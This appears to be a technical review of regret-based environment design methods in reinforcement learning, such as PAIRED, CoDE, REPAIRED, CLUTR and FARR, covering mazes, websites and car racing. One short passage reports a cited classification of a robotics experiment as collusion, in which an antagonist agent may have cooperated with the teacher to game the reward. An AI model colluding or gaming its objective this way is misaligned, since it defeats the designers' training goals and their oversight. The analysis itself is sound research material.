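| | Fixed antagonist | Flexible regret | Combined population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | Same agent throughout | Higher scorer on each level | Highest scorer on each level |
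| Episodes per agent on each level | Several | One | One |
| Estimate | Antagonist's best minus protagonist's average | Half the absolute difference | Group's best minus group's average |
| Negative values | Set to 0 in the best settings | Impossible | Impossible |
| Teachers | One | One | Several, chosen at random |

The fixed antagonist may have done better partly because its teacher had more episodes per level. Suppose the antagonist solves one level 90% of the time and the protagonist solves it 30% of the time, while each solves a second level half the time. If the fixed-antagonist method uses four episodes per student, a single estimate for each level ranks the first level higher about 62% of the time. Flexible regret, with one episode per student, ranks it higher only 33% of the time and ties the two levels half the time.

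Because negative regret is cut off at 0, a teacher with a fixed antagonist gets no reward for a level where the protagonist outscores the antagonist, whereas flexible regret rewards the teacher for it. Flexible regret could therefore lead the teacher to create levels for skills that the protagonist already has. The conditions also differed in which levels earned a reward, not only in whether the teacher had a stable partner.

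The combined population added teachers as well as students, so its weaker results are limited evidence about population regret on its own. If three teachers take turns at random, each builds only about a third of the levels and gets less practice. Tuning may also have contributed. Dennis and colleagues describe searching for good settings for the fixed antagonist and the return-minimizing teacher, but not for the two alternatives.

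A fairer comparison would give every agent the same number of episodes, use one teacher throughout and change only the rule for choosing the antagonist. Even then, fixed roles could win because the two rules reward different levels. To test for coordination specifically, researchers would also need to measure whether the teacher's levels and the antagonist's skills develop together.

Du and colleagues made the students' roles symmetric in a different way, by pairing each of two students, A and B, with its own teacher. The first teacher's reward is A's return minus B's, and the second teacher's is B's return minus A's. Each student is therefore the antagonist on its own teacher's tasks and the protagonist on the other's, and the pairings never change. The teachers choose goals for a simulated robot, such as where to throw a ball, rather than building whole levels.

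In the ball-throwing task, adding the second teacher to a PAIRED-style regret objective improved success slightly. In further tests that included other parts of the method, the second teacher helped in most tasks. This fits the coordination explanation, since symmetry did not hurt when each teacher kept its partner. The support is weak because the tasks and learning algorithm were different and the study did not include flexible regret. A second teacher also doubles the number of goals the students attempt in each training round.

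### Options in later code libraries

*minimax* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) presents a code library that includes population regret as an option. The method, called Population PAIRED, works with two or more students and uses flexible regret when there are exactly two.

The library also makes such experiments faster by running all the students' episodes in parallel on a graphics processor. An ordinary PAIRED run in mazes took 7 hours, compared with 426 hours in an older library. Jiang and colleagues used the library to test ordinary PAIRED, whose agents solved 63% of trials across the test mazes, but they reported no results for Population PAIRED.

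*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) extends the same library to a cooking game in which two agents must cooperate in unfamiliar kitchens. Its code includes scripts for training agents with Population PAIRED, using three kinds of neural network. The other methods in its experiments are domain randomization and two methods that store and replay levels. The experiments don't include ordinary PAIRED, so they can't show whether a changing antagonist works better or worse than a fixed one.

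## Flexible and population regret in web navigation tasks

In mazes, letting the two students swap roles made training worse. A year later, Gur and colleagues tried the same idea on websites, where agents learned with flexible regret but failed to learn with a fixed antagonist. In 2022, much the same team introduced CoDE (Compositional Design of Environments), which combines population regret with a second reward that the teacher receives for adding difficulty only while the agents can cope with it. CoDE did far better than PAIRED, though most of the improvement seems to come from the second reward.

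### A teacher that builds websites

The teacher assembles a website from 40 building blocks, such as text boxes, menus and navigation bars. It chooses the number of pages, then adds blocks one at a time, and it can skip any step. Twenty-six of the blocks are active, meaning that each adds to the agent's task. For example, a "First Name" box adds a first name to the agent's instructions, and the agent must type it into that box. The other 14 blocks, such as footers and product carousels, are distractions or lead to other pages.

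On a site with F fields, an agent earns 1/F for each correct entry and receives a small penalty at every step. At the end it gets 1 for completing the task or −1 for failing. Booking a flight takes a correct entry in every field, so the reward for completing the task is sparse, meaning that an untrained agent almost never gets it. Every site the teacher can build has a solution, which is not true of mazes.

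The test sites covered logging in, entering an address, paying, booking a flight and shopping, each at four levels of difficulty, and none of them appeared in training. *A2Perf* (Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2025) later included this environment as one of three domains in a benchmark for autonomous agents.

### When both students fail

If both students fail at everything, the gap between their returns is close to 0. In 2021, Gur and colleagues gave the example of a shopping site whose home page has many elements but only one button that leads to the right place. Almost every action earns a small penalty, so all returns fall within a narrow range. Such a small gap gives the teacher no signal about whether to make the site smaller. The teacher is then no better than one that builds sites at random, and agents trained on random sites never began to learn because those sites were too complex.

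Partial credit can help, depending on how the teacher uses it. Suppose both students fail a site, but one fills in a single field correctly. Without the step penalty, the returns are as follows.

| Site | Better student | Other student | Gap if the antagonist is better | Gap if the protagonist is better | Flexible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fields | −0.8 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 fields | −0.9 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

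Flexible regret is higher on the smaller site whichever student did better, so it rewards the teacher for building smaller sites. With fixed roles, the smaller site gives the teacher more reward only when the antagonist is ahead. When the protagonist is ahead, the larger site gives more, because its regret is −0.1 rather than −0.2. If the students are equally good, these effects cancel out over many sites. PAIRED reduces this problem by using the antagonist's best episode, since the best of several episodes usually beats the protagonist's average.

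Flexible regret is still small on such sites, and it is 0 when both students earn the same. The 2021 paper acknowledges that flexible regret also fails in the shopping example.

Role-swapping is also meant to prevent training from stalling, as it does when a fixed antagonist stops improving. As in mazes, however, a positive regret signal does not guarantee harder levels.

### The chain example

In 2022, Gur and colleagues used a chain example to argue that even true regret can be the wrong thing to maximize when every level is solvable and reward depends only on success. A better antagonist would therefore not necessarily have solved the problem in web navigation.

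The agent starts at one end of a chain and must make N moves to the right. It gets 1 for reaching the far end in time and −1 otherwise. Suppose it moves right with probability p at each step and the time limit leaves no room for a wrong move. Its chance of success is then p^N, and its value is

V(π) = p^N × 1 + (1 − p^N) × (−1) = 2p^N − 1

The best policy always moves right and earns 1 on a chain of any length, so

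true regret = 1 − (2p^N − 1) = 2(1 − p^N)

True regret rises with every added move. If the agent gets each move right with probability p = 0.5, true regret is 1 for a single move and 1.998 for ten, when the agent succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. A teacher that maximizes true regret would therefore add as many elements as possible to a website.

The reward from the mazes changes this because it pays less for slower successes. With that reward and a limit of 250 steps, the best return on the chain is 1 − 0.9 × N/250 and true regret is

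(1 − p^N) × (1 − 0.9 × N/250)

At p = 0.5, this peaks at a chain of 8 moves. When practice raises p to 0.9, the peak moves to 31. The time bonus therefore does produce a curriculum, but a hard one, because the agent completes the 8-move chain about 0.4% of the time at p = 0.5 and the 31-move chain about 4% of the time at p = 0.9.

The two papers treat the web task's reward differently. The 2021 paper counts the penalty per step as an incentive for efficiency, while the 2022 paper analyzes the task as if only success mattered, although its agents receive the same kind of penalty. With a penalty of c per step and a fixed limit of T steps, an agent that always fails a task requiring N moves has a true regret of 2 + c(T − N). Each extra move the task requires lowers this regret by only c, so a small penalty favors short tasks only weakly. The example also depends on the time limit. An agent that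 moves at random on a chain of N moves will reach the end more often than not if it has about N² steps.

The chain example assumes a near-perfect antagonist. With a weak antagonist, the gap peaks at chains of moderate length, and when neither student ever succeeds, the gap is 0 everywhere. So PAIRED could fail either because the teacher builds tasks that are too long or because it gets no signal. In the 2022 experiments on grid tasks, the PAIRED teacher failed to generate complex tasks, which fits a missing signal better than it fits the chain example.

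### Averaging before taking the maximum

In CoDE, each agent plays M episodes on a site. The estimate first averages each agent's returns and then compares the averages:

population regret = highest average return in the group − mean of all the average returns

With two agents, population regret is half the absolute difference between their average returns. PAIRED instead uses the return from the antagonist's single best episode. Averaging each agent's returns before comparing them makes the estimate less sensitive to one lucky success, which matters most on hard websites.

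The table gives the standard deviation of each estimate when two equally good agents play two episodes each and earn 1 for success and 0 for failure. Population regret is doubled to put both estimates on the same scale.

| Success rate of both agents | Antagonist's best episode minus protagonist's average | Population regret, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

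Averaging cuts the noise by almost half at a success rate of 0.1, but makes no useful difference at 0.9.

Averaging makes the estimate steadier, but it discards the evidence that a single success provides, so the estimate is far too low when all the agents are weak. On the hard level from the four-level example, the best-episode estimate approaches the protagonist's true regret of 0.8 as the number of episodes grows. The antagonist's average approaches only 0.05, so population regret approaches 0.025.

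Gur and colleagues argue that more agents might help, since the best of a large group should come closer to the best possible policy. But their main comparison used only two, to match PAIRED.

### Paying the teacher for difficulty

Population regret still gives no direction when all the agents fail equally, so CoDE adds a difficulty incentive. Let N be the number of elements the teacher adds, N_max the most it could add, and R the return of the best agent on that site. With a success threshold β and a failure threshold δ,

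difficulty incentive = N/N_max if R > β, and −N/N_max if R < δ

Between the thresholds it is 0. The teacher's whole reward is a weighted sum:

teacher's reward = (1 − α) × population regret + α × difficulty incentive

Suppose the teacher can add up to 40 elements to a site and adds 20. Its incentive is 0.5 if the best agent succeeds and −0.5 if that agent fails. With 10 elements, the incentive after a failure would be −0.25, so when every agent fails and regret is 0, the incentive still pushes the teacher toward simpler sites.

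The next table uses invented figures to apply the incentive to a task like the chain. The best agent handles each element correctly with probability 0.95. Its return is 1 if it gets every element right and −1 otherwise.

| Elements | Best agent's success rate | Its true regret | Expected difficulty incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 1.02 | −0.01 |
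| 40 | 0.13 | 1.74 | −0.74 |

True regret is highest for the largest site, but the incentive peaks at six elements. If the agent's accuracy rises to 0.98, the incentive peaks at 16 elements, so the sites grow as the agent improves.

In practice, the researchers did not count elements. They replaced N with a quantity based on how likely the teacher was to skip at each step:

−(sum over all steps of log of the probability of skipping)

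A step with a 50% chance of skipping contributes 0.69, and one with a 10% chance contributes 2.3. CoDE also scaled the incentive by the best agent's return and set both thresholds to 0. The 2021 method, Flexible b-PAIRED (b for budget), multiplied this quantity by the best agent's return. With thresholds of 0, the two rules are the same apart from a constant, provided that CoDE scales by the absolute value of the return.

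Tying the reward to each decision to skip may also make the teacher easier to train. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that a PAIRED teacher must finish a whole environment before it receives a single reward, while both students keep changing. This makes it hard to tell which of the teacher's choices mattered. Mead and colleagues address this problem differently, by having their teacher build the level while the student moves through it, so the teacher can receive rewards along the way.

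The incentive works only if extra elements make a task harder. Gur and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true of some tasks. Mazes are probably one example, because a dozen walls in a line can obstruct an agent more than 50 scattered ones. Their early tests also suggested that the incentive does not suit open-ended tasks with no final goal.

### Results on websites and grid tasks

The 2021 experiment compared PAIRED and Flexible PAIRED, each with and without the difficulty incentive. Without the incentive, Flexible PAIRED learned but PAIRED did not. The incentive improved both, and with it Flexible PAIRED succeeded on more than 80% of the easiest test tasks. A baseline that added elements to the websites on a fixed schedule learned faster than Flexible PAIRED at first, but its success rate fell sharply once the sites became too hard for its agents.

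CoDE widened the lead over PAIRED. The table shows success rates on the five kinds of test site, averaged over five training runs.

| Test site | PAIRED | CoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 20% | 92% |
| Address | 8% | 98% |
| Payment | 16% | 93% |
| Flight booking | 20% | 95% |
| Shopping | 6% | 95% |

Another baseline rewarded the teacher for any change in a single agent's return between training steps. It did about as badly as PAIRED, with success rates from 2% to 23%.

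In the grid tasks, agents had to carry out a series of steps, such as picking up a key, opening a door and dropping a ball into a box. The teacher chose which steps to include, and the software placed the objects at random. Agents earned a reward only for finishing a step. CoDE agents solved 45% of these tasks and PAIRED agents solved 16%.

Gur and colleagues also trained CoDE with 3,500 building blocks taken from 200 real websites. On unseen sites made from real web data, its success rate ranged from 63% on logins at the second of four difficulty levels to 9% on the hardest payment forms. The experiment shows that CoDE could handle a larger set of blocks, but it does not compare estimators because Gur and colleagues reported no PAIRED results for it. Web environments have since become more realistic. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses 65 full multi-page websites that keep a record of what the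 agent has done, and describes pipelines that generate tasks a program can verify.

### How much came from the estimator

CoDE differs from PAIRED in both its regret estimate and its difficulty incentive, so the 92% to 98% success rates are weak evidence about the effect of population regret alone. Several ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method, help to separate the effects of the two differences.

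Population regret and the incentive both improved training, but the incentive helped more. Without the incentive, population regret still beat PAIRED, whose training stalled on the harder sites, especially shopping and flight booking. Agents trained with population regret kept learning on those sites, though much more slowly than with full CoDE. Agents trained with the incentive but without population regret did well on easier tasks such as payment and fell behind full CoDE on more complicated ones.

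Success on the web tasks rose consistently as the researchers gave the incentive more weight. With a very small weight, performance declined during training because the teacher could not adapt to the agents' skill. On the grid tasks, where the agents often earned no reward, maximizing regret led to poor results until the researchers added the incentive.

Other settings mattered just as much. The table averages the success rates that the 2022 paper reports for the five test sites.

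| Episodes per agent | Thresholds β and δ | Weight α | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 65% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.8 | 48% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.9 | 57% |

Raising the thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2 made the teacher add complexity only when the agents were doing very well. This cut average success by 63 percentage points to 29%, which is still about twice PAIRED's average of 14%.

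Success was highest when population regret was averaged over two episodes, which is surprising because averaging over more episodes makes the estimate more accurate. With four episodes, success rose from 65% to 90% when the weight on regret was cut from 0.2 to 0.1, so the more accurate estimate may have lowered success.

One possible reason is that noise in the estimate was useful. Noise biases the estimate towards sites that the agents solve about half the time, so the teacher proposes more of them. On these sites, the bias falls from 0.19 with two episodes per agent to 0.11 with six. The estimate then depends more on real differences between the two agents, which may matter less for learning. Extra episodes also mean that the agents practise on fewer different sites for the same amount of practice, and they change the average return that the difficulty incentive uses. The ablations do not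 distinguish between these explanations.

### Why swapping roles helped here and hurt in mazes

Dennis and colleagues attributed their maze result to lost coordination between the teacher and the antagonist. Coordination may be less useful on websites, and losing it could even help. If the teacher and a fixed antagonist coordinated perfectly, the gap would equal true regret, and the chain example suggests that the teacher would then build sites that are far too large. Neither team measured coordination, so this argument is still theoretical.

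Partial credit offers a simpler explanation. On websites, two failing students often earn slightly different returns, and flexible regret can turn that difference into a preference for smaller sites. In a maze, every failed attempt earns 0, so swapping roles gives no such help at the start. The poor results of regret alone on the grid tasks, where partial credit was rarer, are consistent with this explanation. A direct test would remove the reward for individual fields and compare fixed with flexible roles again.

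A stuck antagonist could also account for the difference. In mazes, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* found that the antagonist stayed ahead of the protagonist, so swapping their roles would have changed little. On websites PAIRED stalled, as it would with a stuck antagonist. But it would also stall if both students kept failing and the gap between their returns stayed close to 0, and the published success rates do not show which student was ahead.

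Impossible levels are a less promising explanation. Unlike the website teacher, the maze teacher can build them, but they earn it no reward under either rule, so they give fixed roles no obvious advantage.

When neither method had the difficulty incentive in the 2021 experiment, Flexible PAIRED learned and PAIRED failed, so Flexible PAIRED's advantage on websites did not depend on that incentive. The experiment does not isolate the effect of role-swapping, because the two methods also differed in how they used each student's episodes, as they did in the maze test.

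Unequal tuning could explain at least part of the reversal. Dennis and colleagues tuned the fixed antagonist in mazes, while Gur and colleagues tuned CoDE on websites. Changing CoDE's thresholds alone moved its success rate by more than 60 points.

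## Car racing: when the antagonist pulls ahead

In a car-racing task, PAIRED trained protagonists that could barely drive. The antagonist pulled ahead early in training, and the teacher settled on simple tracks that preserved its lead. Later versions of PAIRED raised the protagonist's average test score from 26 points to as much as 641 while still rewarding the teacher for the gap between the two agents' scores, so a poor regret estimate cannot fully explain the original failure.

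### The task

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* adapted the driving game CarRacing so that a teacher could design the tracks. The teacher picks up to 12 cells on a 10 by 10 grid, one at a time. These cells are the control points for the track, a smooth closed curve that bends towards them. The teacher sees the points it has placed so far but nothing about the students.

Both students then drive the finished track. Each sees a small image of the car and the road from above and controls the steering, gas and brake. A student earns points for every new stretch of road it reaches and loses 0.1 points per time step, so

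return = 1,000 × share of the track covered − 0.1 × time steps

A training episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a full lap earns between 900 and 1,000 points. An unfinished lap still earns points, unlike a failed attempt at a maze.

The test uses copies of 20 Formula One tracks, including Monza and Silverstone, whose shapes are too intricate to describe with 12 control points. Ten protagonists, each trained for 5 million steps, averaged 26 points across these tracks, compared with 342 for agents trained on random tracks. The time limits on the test tracks average 1,950 steps, which caps the average time penalty at 195 points, so the protagonists covered at most 22% of the track on average.

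Two later papers report the same PAIRED scores as the first on all 20 tracks, so all apparently describe the same ten runs. The three papers analyze one failure in different ways and do not show how often it would recur.

### How the protagonist falls behind

The students use the same network and learning algorithm and train on the same tracks, but they start with different random weights, so either could get ahead by chance. The teacher's reward is positive only when the antagonist leads and negative when the protagonist does, so the teacher learns to build more of the kinds of track that favor the antagonist and fewer of those that favor the protagonist. This could turn a small accidental lead for the antagonist into a lasting one.

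Mediratta and colleagues found that the teacher's early tracks exposed weaknesses that the protagonist never overcame. The protagonist's return on the training tracks levelled off and stayed below the antagonist's. The tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps, but the antagonist still outperformed the protagonist on them. At 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that were easy for the antagonist. It also failed on the tracks of the original CarRacing game.

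The protagonist learned surprisingly little from easy tracks, which should help a struggling driver. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that training on the wrong tracks at the start can leave an agent unable to learn anything later. The protagonist may have settled into driving badly and stopped trying alternatives. The original settings gave neither student any reward for varying its actions, and adding one later helped a lot.

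### Why the teacher stays with simple tracks

The figures in this example are invented, but they follow the game's reward rule.

| Track | Best return | Antagonist | Protagonist | True regret | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 970 | 900 | 100 | 870 | 800 |
| Winding | 930 | 350 | 50 | 880 | 300 |

True regret is almost the same on both tracks, but the gap is much larger on the round one because the antagonist has mastered it. A teacher that builds mostly round tracks has an expected reward of about 800. When it builds a winding track, it gets 300, so the next update makes winding tracks less likely.

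This would change only if the protagonist improved. If it learned to earn 850 on the round track, the gap there would fall to 50, and the winding track would become the better choice for the teacher. This is roughly what happened in mazes, where the protagonist adapted and the teacher had to find new weaknesses. In car racing the protagonist did not adapt, so the teacher could keep earning a high reward with the same tracks.

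*CLUTR* (Azad, Gur and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that a large gap may reflect a quirk of one student and teach nothing that transfers to other tracks. If the antagonist becomes much better than the protagonist, the teacher also has too little incentive to create new and varied tasks.

The gap underestimates true regret by only 70 points on the round track. The error is large on the winding track because the antagonist's own regret is large there. Correcting that error would remove the teacher's preference for round tracks, but it might not help the protagonist. Every track that a car can lap in time has a best return between 900 and 1,000, so true regret is highest, to within 100 points, wherever the protagonist scores lowest. A protagonist that cannot drive a round track would then get the tracks it drives worst.

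### Favoring the antagonist on a shared track

*AI Finds A Way* classifies the failed robotics experiment with joint resistance as collusion. It suggests that the antagonist may even have cooperated by learning to return to positions that let the teacher recognize it.

That kind of collusion is impossible in car racing because the teacher finishes designing the track before either student drives it, and both students drive the same one. Using the same track keeps the comparison fair, but the teacher can still favor the antagonist by choosing tracks that suit it.

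Hiding the student's identity from the teacher might have helped in the robotics task, but it would not help in car racing, where the teacher never observed the students. The remedies researchers tried there change what the students practise, how they learn or how the teacher builds tracks.

### Giving each student its own store of tracks

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* proposed REPAIRED, short for Replay-Enhanced PAIRED. About half the time, the teacher builds a new track and both students drive it. Only the teacher learns from these attempts, using the gap between the students as before. The rest of the time, each student practises on a track from its own store.

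Each student's store keeps the tracks on which that student appears to have the most regret. The scoring function takes both students' episodes as input and swaps their roles for the antagonist's store, so that it estimates the antagonist's regret there. The experiments used the MaxMC score, which compares the best return so far on a track with the return the student predicts. The teacher therefore still trains on the gap between the two students' returns, but that gap no longer directly determines which tracks they practise on.

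This could help both students. The protagonist can go back to older tracks after the teacher moves on to simpler ones. The antagonist can practise on tracks it finds hard, which should make its return a better substitute for the best possible return.

REPAIRED raised the average test score from 26 to 295, and its teacher built more complex tracks. Training on random tracks still scored higher, at 342, and Robust PLR scored 531. Robust PLR trains a single student on a store of high-scoring random tracks, with no antagonist or trained teacher. Storing and replaying tracks clearly helped, but this comparison gives no evidence that the PAIRED teacher supplied better tracks than random generation did.

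REPAIRED's improvement over PAIRED may also have another source. Its teacher received a small bonus for varied choices, while the PAIRED teacher received none.

### Letting the students imitate each other

Mediratta and colleagues tried to close the gap directly with behavioral cloning, which trains one agent to copy another's actions. The antagonist already drives the teacher's tracks well, so the protagonist can learn from it. The protagonist copies the antagonist in the one-way version, and the two copy each other in the two-way version.

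Copying takes the form of an extra penalty in the student's training objective:

student's loss = usual loss + c × KL(other student's choices ‖ student's own choices)

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The training program calculates it in the situations the copying student encounters.

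For example, suppose that at a sharp bend the antagonist brakes with probability 0.9 and the protagonist with probability 0.1. (The real controls are continuous, but the principle is the same.) The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76

If the protagonist raises its probability of braking to 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.37. The protagonist can learn to brake more often even if it has never got round the bend itself.

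The researchers also tested an entropy bonus, which rewards the teacher and both students for varying their choices. Entropy is zero for a teacher that always picks the same cell and highest when all cells are equally likely. Without such a bonus, a teacher can stop exploring almost completely. If a winding track requires four choices that the teacher makes with a probability of only 1% each, the teacher will build that track about once in 100 million attempts, even if its other choices are certain.

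Mediratta and colleagues ran the same variants in mazes with exactly 25 wall placements and in mazes with 0 to 60. The car results are averages over ten training runs, and the maze results are averages over five.

| Method | Car racing, average return | Mazes solved after training with 25 walls | Mazes solved after training with 0 to 60 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| One-way imitation | 129 | 18% | 49% |
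| Two-way imitation | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| One-way imitation and bonus | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Two-way imitation and bonus | 641 | 39% | 45% |

In car racing, imitation alone helped a little, and the entropy bonus helped far more. Combining the bonus with two-way imitation gave the best result, beating Robust PLR's score of 531. With the bonus, the teacher built tracks that had sharper turns and began to resemble real circuits.

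The effect of one-way imitation is harder to judge. It added about 100 points to plain PAIRED's score, but combining it with the entropy bonus scored 112 points lower than using the bonus alone. The settings listed for imitation include smaller entropy bonuses than those used when the bonus was tested alone, so these results may not isolate the effect of imitation.

Two-way imitation worked better in car racing, which seems odd because it trains the stronger student to copy the weaker one. One possible reason is that it closes the gap from both sides. Once the antagonist's lead on round tracks shrinks, the teacher gets less reward from them and has an incentive to try other tracks. However, two-way imitation may weaken the antagonist, and identical students would give the teacher no guidance.

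Imitation seems most useful when one student is far behind, and the maze results fit this account. Two-way imitation did worse than plain PAIRED in both kinds of maze. Mediratta and colleagues point out that in the 25-wall mazes the students already earned similar returns, so the antagonist had no need to copy the protagonist.

Tuning may account for some of the improvement in car racing. Mediratta and colleagues tried entropy bonuses of up to 0.2 for the teacher, while the original search tried only 0 and 0.01. Both teams chose their settings partly based on performance on three of the 20 test tracks.

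### Changing the generator while keeping the gap

The entropy bonus raised the average score from 26 to 498 without changing the regret estimator. This suggests that much of the original failure came from how the agents explored. But the teacher and the students all received the bonus, so the result does not show which of them needed it.

CLUTR tests the teacher's part more directly. Azad and colleagues kept the gap and the fixed roles but changed how the teacher specifies a track. They first trained a neural network on a million random tracks to compress each one into 64 numbers and rebuild it from them. During the students' training, the teacher picks 64 numbers, and the second half of the network, the decoder, turns them into a track. Because the teacher makes one choice per track instead of 12, it avoids the PAIRED teacher's difficulty in linking its reward to particular choices.

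With this change, the average score rose from 26 to 276, and the two students performed similarly throughout training. Azad and colleagues had kept the decoder fixed so that the teacher would not have to learn what tracks look like while learning which ones to choose. When they let the decoder change during training, the score fell by 29% but was still 7.6 times PAIRED's. Training the decoder on random tracks may also have made it harder for the teacher to fall back on only simple ones.

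Mediratta and colleagues went further and removed the trained teacher. They started from ACCEL, a method that stores high-scoring levels, makes small random edits to them and keeps the edited copies that also score well. ACCEL normally trains one student and scores levels by positive value loss, which is based on that student's own predictions. Their version, PAIRED+Evo, adds an antagonist and scores levels by the gap. They also tried it with flexible regret, and ran these versions on mazes and a walking robot but not on car racing.

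| Method | Source of levels | Score | Test mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Trained teacher | Gap | 21% |
| PAIRED+Evo | Random edits | Gap | 50% |
| PAIRED+Evo with flexible roles | Random edits | Flexible regret | 36% |
| ACCEL | Random edits | Positive value loss | 61% |

Replacing the trained teacher while keeping the gap as the regret estimator added 29 percentage points, and then replacing the gap with positive value loss added another 11. If these figures are right, the teacher contributed more to PAIRED's poor performance in mazes than the estimator did. PAIRED+Evo also performed between PAIRED and ACCEL on the walking robot.

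The split is only approximate. With five runs per method, the standard error for PAIRED+Evo is 14 points, which is larger than the difference between its result and ACCEL's. PAIRED+Evo also stores and replays levels, so it differs from PAIRED in more than where new levels come from. The paper's description and pseudocode of PAIRED+Evo use the gap as the score, but its list of settings gives positive value loss instead. If that entry is correct, the comparison provides little evidence about the gap.

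In the earlier maze test, Dennis and colleagues attributed the poor performance of flexible regret to lost coordination. Random edits cannot coordinate with an antagonist, yet flexible roles again did worse than fixed ones in car racing. The poor performance may therefore have another cause, although the 14-point difference is also within the noise.

Imitation worked well with random edits. In a later comparison with ten runs per method, PAIRED+Evo with one-way imitation solved 79% of the test mazes and ACCEL solved 75%. A score based on the gap can therefore work about as well as one based on a student's own predictions, at least when the protagonist learns from the antagonist and no trained teacher builds the levels.

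### Fixed and flexible roles on the race track

Azad and colleagues also compared fixed and flexible roles in car racing, using ten runs for each combination.

| Method | Fixed roles | Flexible roles |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 257 |
| CLUTR | 276 | 468 |

Flexible roles added about 200 points to both methods, far more than the standard errors of 16 to 24 points. This looks similar to the result on websites, where flexible roles also got failing training to work.

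However, the flexible-role and fixed-role runs differed in which student was tested. With flexible roles neither student is the protagonist, so Azad and colleagues tested whichever one had earned more at the end of training. With fixed roles they tested the protagonist, even though the antagonist was by then driving much better on the training tracks. Some of PAIRED's improvement from 26 to 257 may therefore come from testing the better student.

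Training also lasted longer with fixed roles (5 million steps) than with flexible ones (2 million). The tracks in the fixed-role PAIRED runs became much simpler after about 2 million steps, so the flexible runs stopped around when a similar simplification might have begun.

Flexible regret would not necessarily prevent such a decline. In the two-track example, flexible regret is 400 on the round track and 150 on the winding one, so the teacher would still prefer the round track. When both methods used flexible roles, PAIRED's two students remained further apart than CLUTR's.

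CLUTR gives better evidence that flexible roles help. Its students performed about equally with fixed roles, so choosing the better student should matter much less, but its score still rose from 276 to 468 with flexible roles. Azad and colleagues also report that the CLUTR agent earned more reward with flexible roles throughout training, so the different run lengths are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

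In mazes, the same researchers found little difference. PAIRED solved 44% of the test mazes with fixed roles and 43% with flexible ones, while CLUTR solved 64% and 58%, respectively. The flexible runs had half as much training, so we can't conclude from these figures that flexible roles are worse.

Testing both students from the fixed-role PAIRED runs on the Formula One tracks at 2 million and 5 million steps would show how much of the improvement in car racing came from the change of estimator.

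## Comparing against a near-optimal agent

The gap between the antagonist's and protagonist's returns understates the protagonist's regret by however much the antagonist falls short of the best possible return, so a stronger comparison agent would give a better estimate. Training a fresh agent on every level the teacher evaluates is one option, but it takes so much compute that the teacher can evaluate only a few levels. In simple tasks, a program can instead calculate the best return exactly. Few tasks allow this, but experiments in those tasks give the clearest evidence of how a poor estimate changes what the protagonist learns.

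### A specialist for each level

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) introduced FARR, which starts from a teacher that minimizes the protagonist's return. Such a teacher normally picks impossible levels, and FARR discourages it from doing so.

The designer first sets a threshold λ, the lowest return that an ideal agent should expect in real use. For each level under consideration, FARR trains a separate agent, the evaluator, on that level alone, with the same algorithm and settings as the protagonist. The evaluator's return serves as an estimate of the best possible return. The level then gets a score, which the teacher tries to make as low as possible:

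score = protagonist's return, if the evaluator's return is at least λ

score = C, otherwise

C is a large positive constant, so a level that fails the test is the worst choice the teacher can make. The protagonist still learns from the ordinary reward.

Lanier and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can try to fetch a bowl without knowing which cabinet holds it. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle one is harder and the right one is locked. They set λ to 1 and C to 500. The other payoffs in this table are invented.

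| | Left | Middle | Locked | Locked, under FARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tries to fetch the bowl | 3 | 1 | −5 | 500 |
| Robot does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Without FARR, the teacher can always hide the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot does best by never trying. With FARR, the teacher's best choice is the middle cabinet, and the robot learns to try every time. Lanier and colleagues prove that, in general, if C is higher than any return the protagonist could earn, every infeasible level is worse for the teacher than every feasible one. The equilibria are then the same as if the designer had removed the infeasible levels by hand.

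FARR uses the best return only as a cutoff, so it often chooses different levels than a regret-maximizing teacher would. Suppose the cutoff λ is 0.3, and the protagonist earns 0.5 on a level where the best return is 0.9 and 0.3 on a level where the best return is 0.4. Regret is higher on the first level (0.4 against 0.1), but FARR chooses the second because the protagonist's return is lower there.

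When the best return on a level is above λ, an evaluator's error changes the teacher's decision only if the evaluator's own return falls below λ. If λ is 0.5 and the best return is 0.8, an evaluator that earns 0.6 leads to the same decision as a perfect one, but an evaluator that earns 0.4 makes the teacher reject the level, however much the protagonist could have learned from it.

### How FARR compared with PAIRED

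Lanier and colleagues replaced PAIRED's gradient updates to the teacher with Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that keeps a growing collection of protagonist policies and levels. In each round, PSRO calculates an equilibrium mixture of the policies and levels collected so far and trains a new protagonist policy against that mixture of levels. It then adds three random levels and trains an evaluator for each.

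The main experiments compared FARR with domain randomization, a return-minimizing teacher and a regret-maximizing teacher. The regret-maximizing teacher used PAIRED's objective, but it estimated the best achievable return with the same kind of evaluator as FARR. This comparison therefore tested whether regret was the right objective but did not test how well PAIRED's antagonist estimated it.

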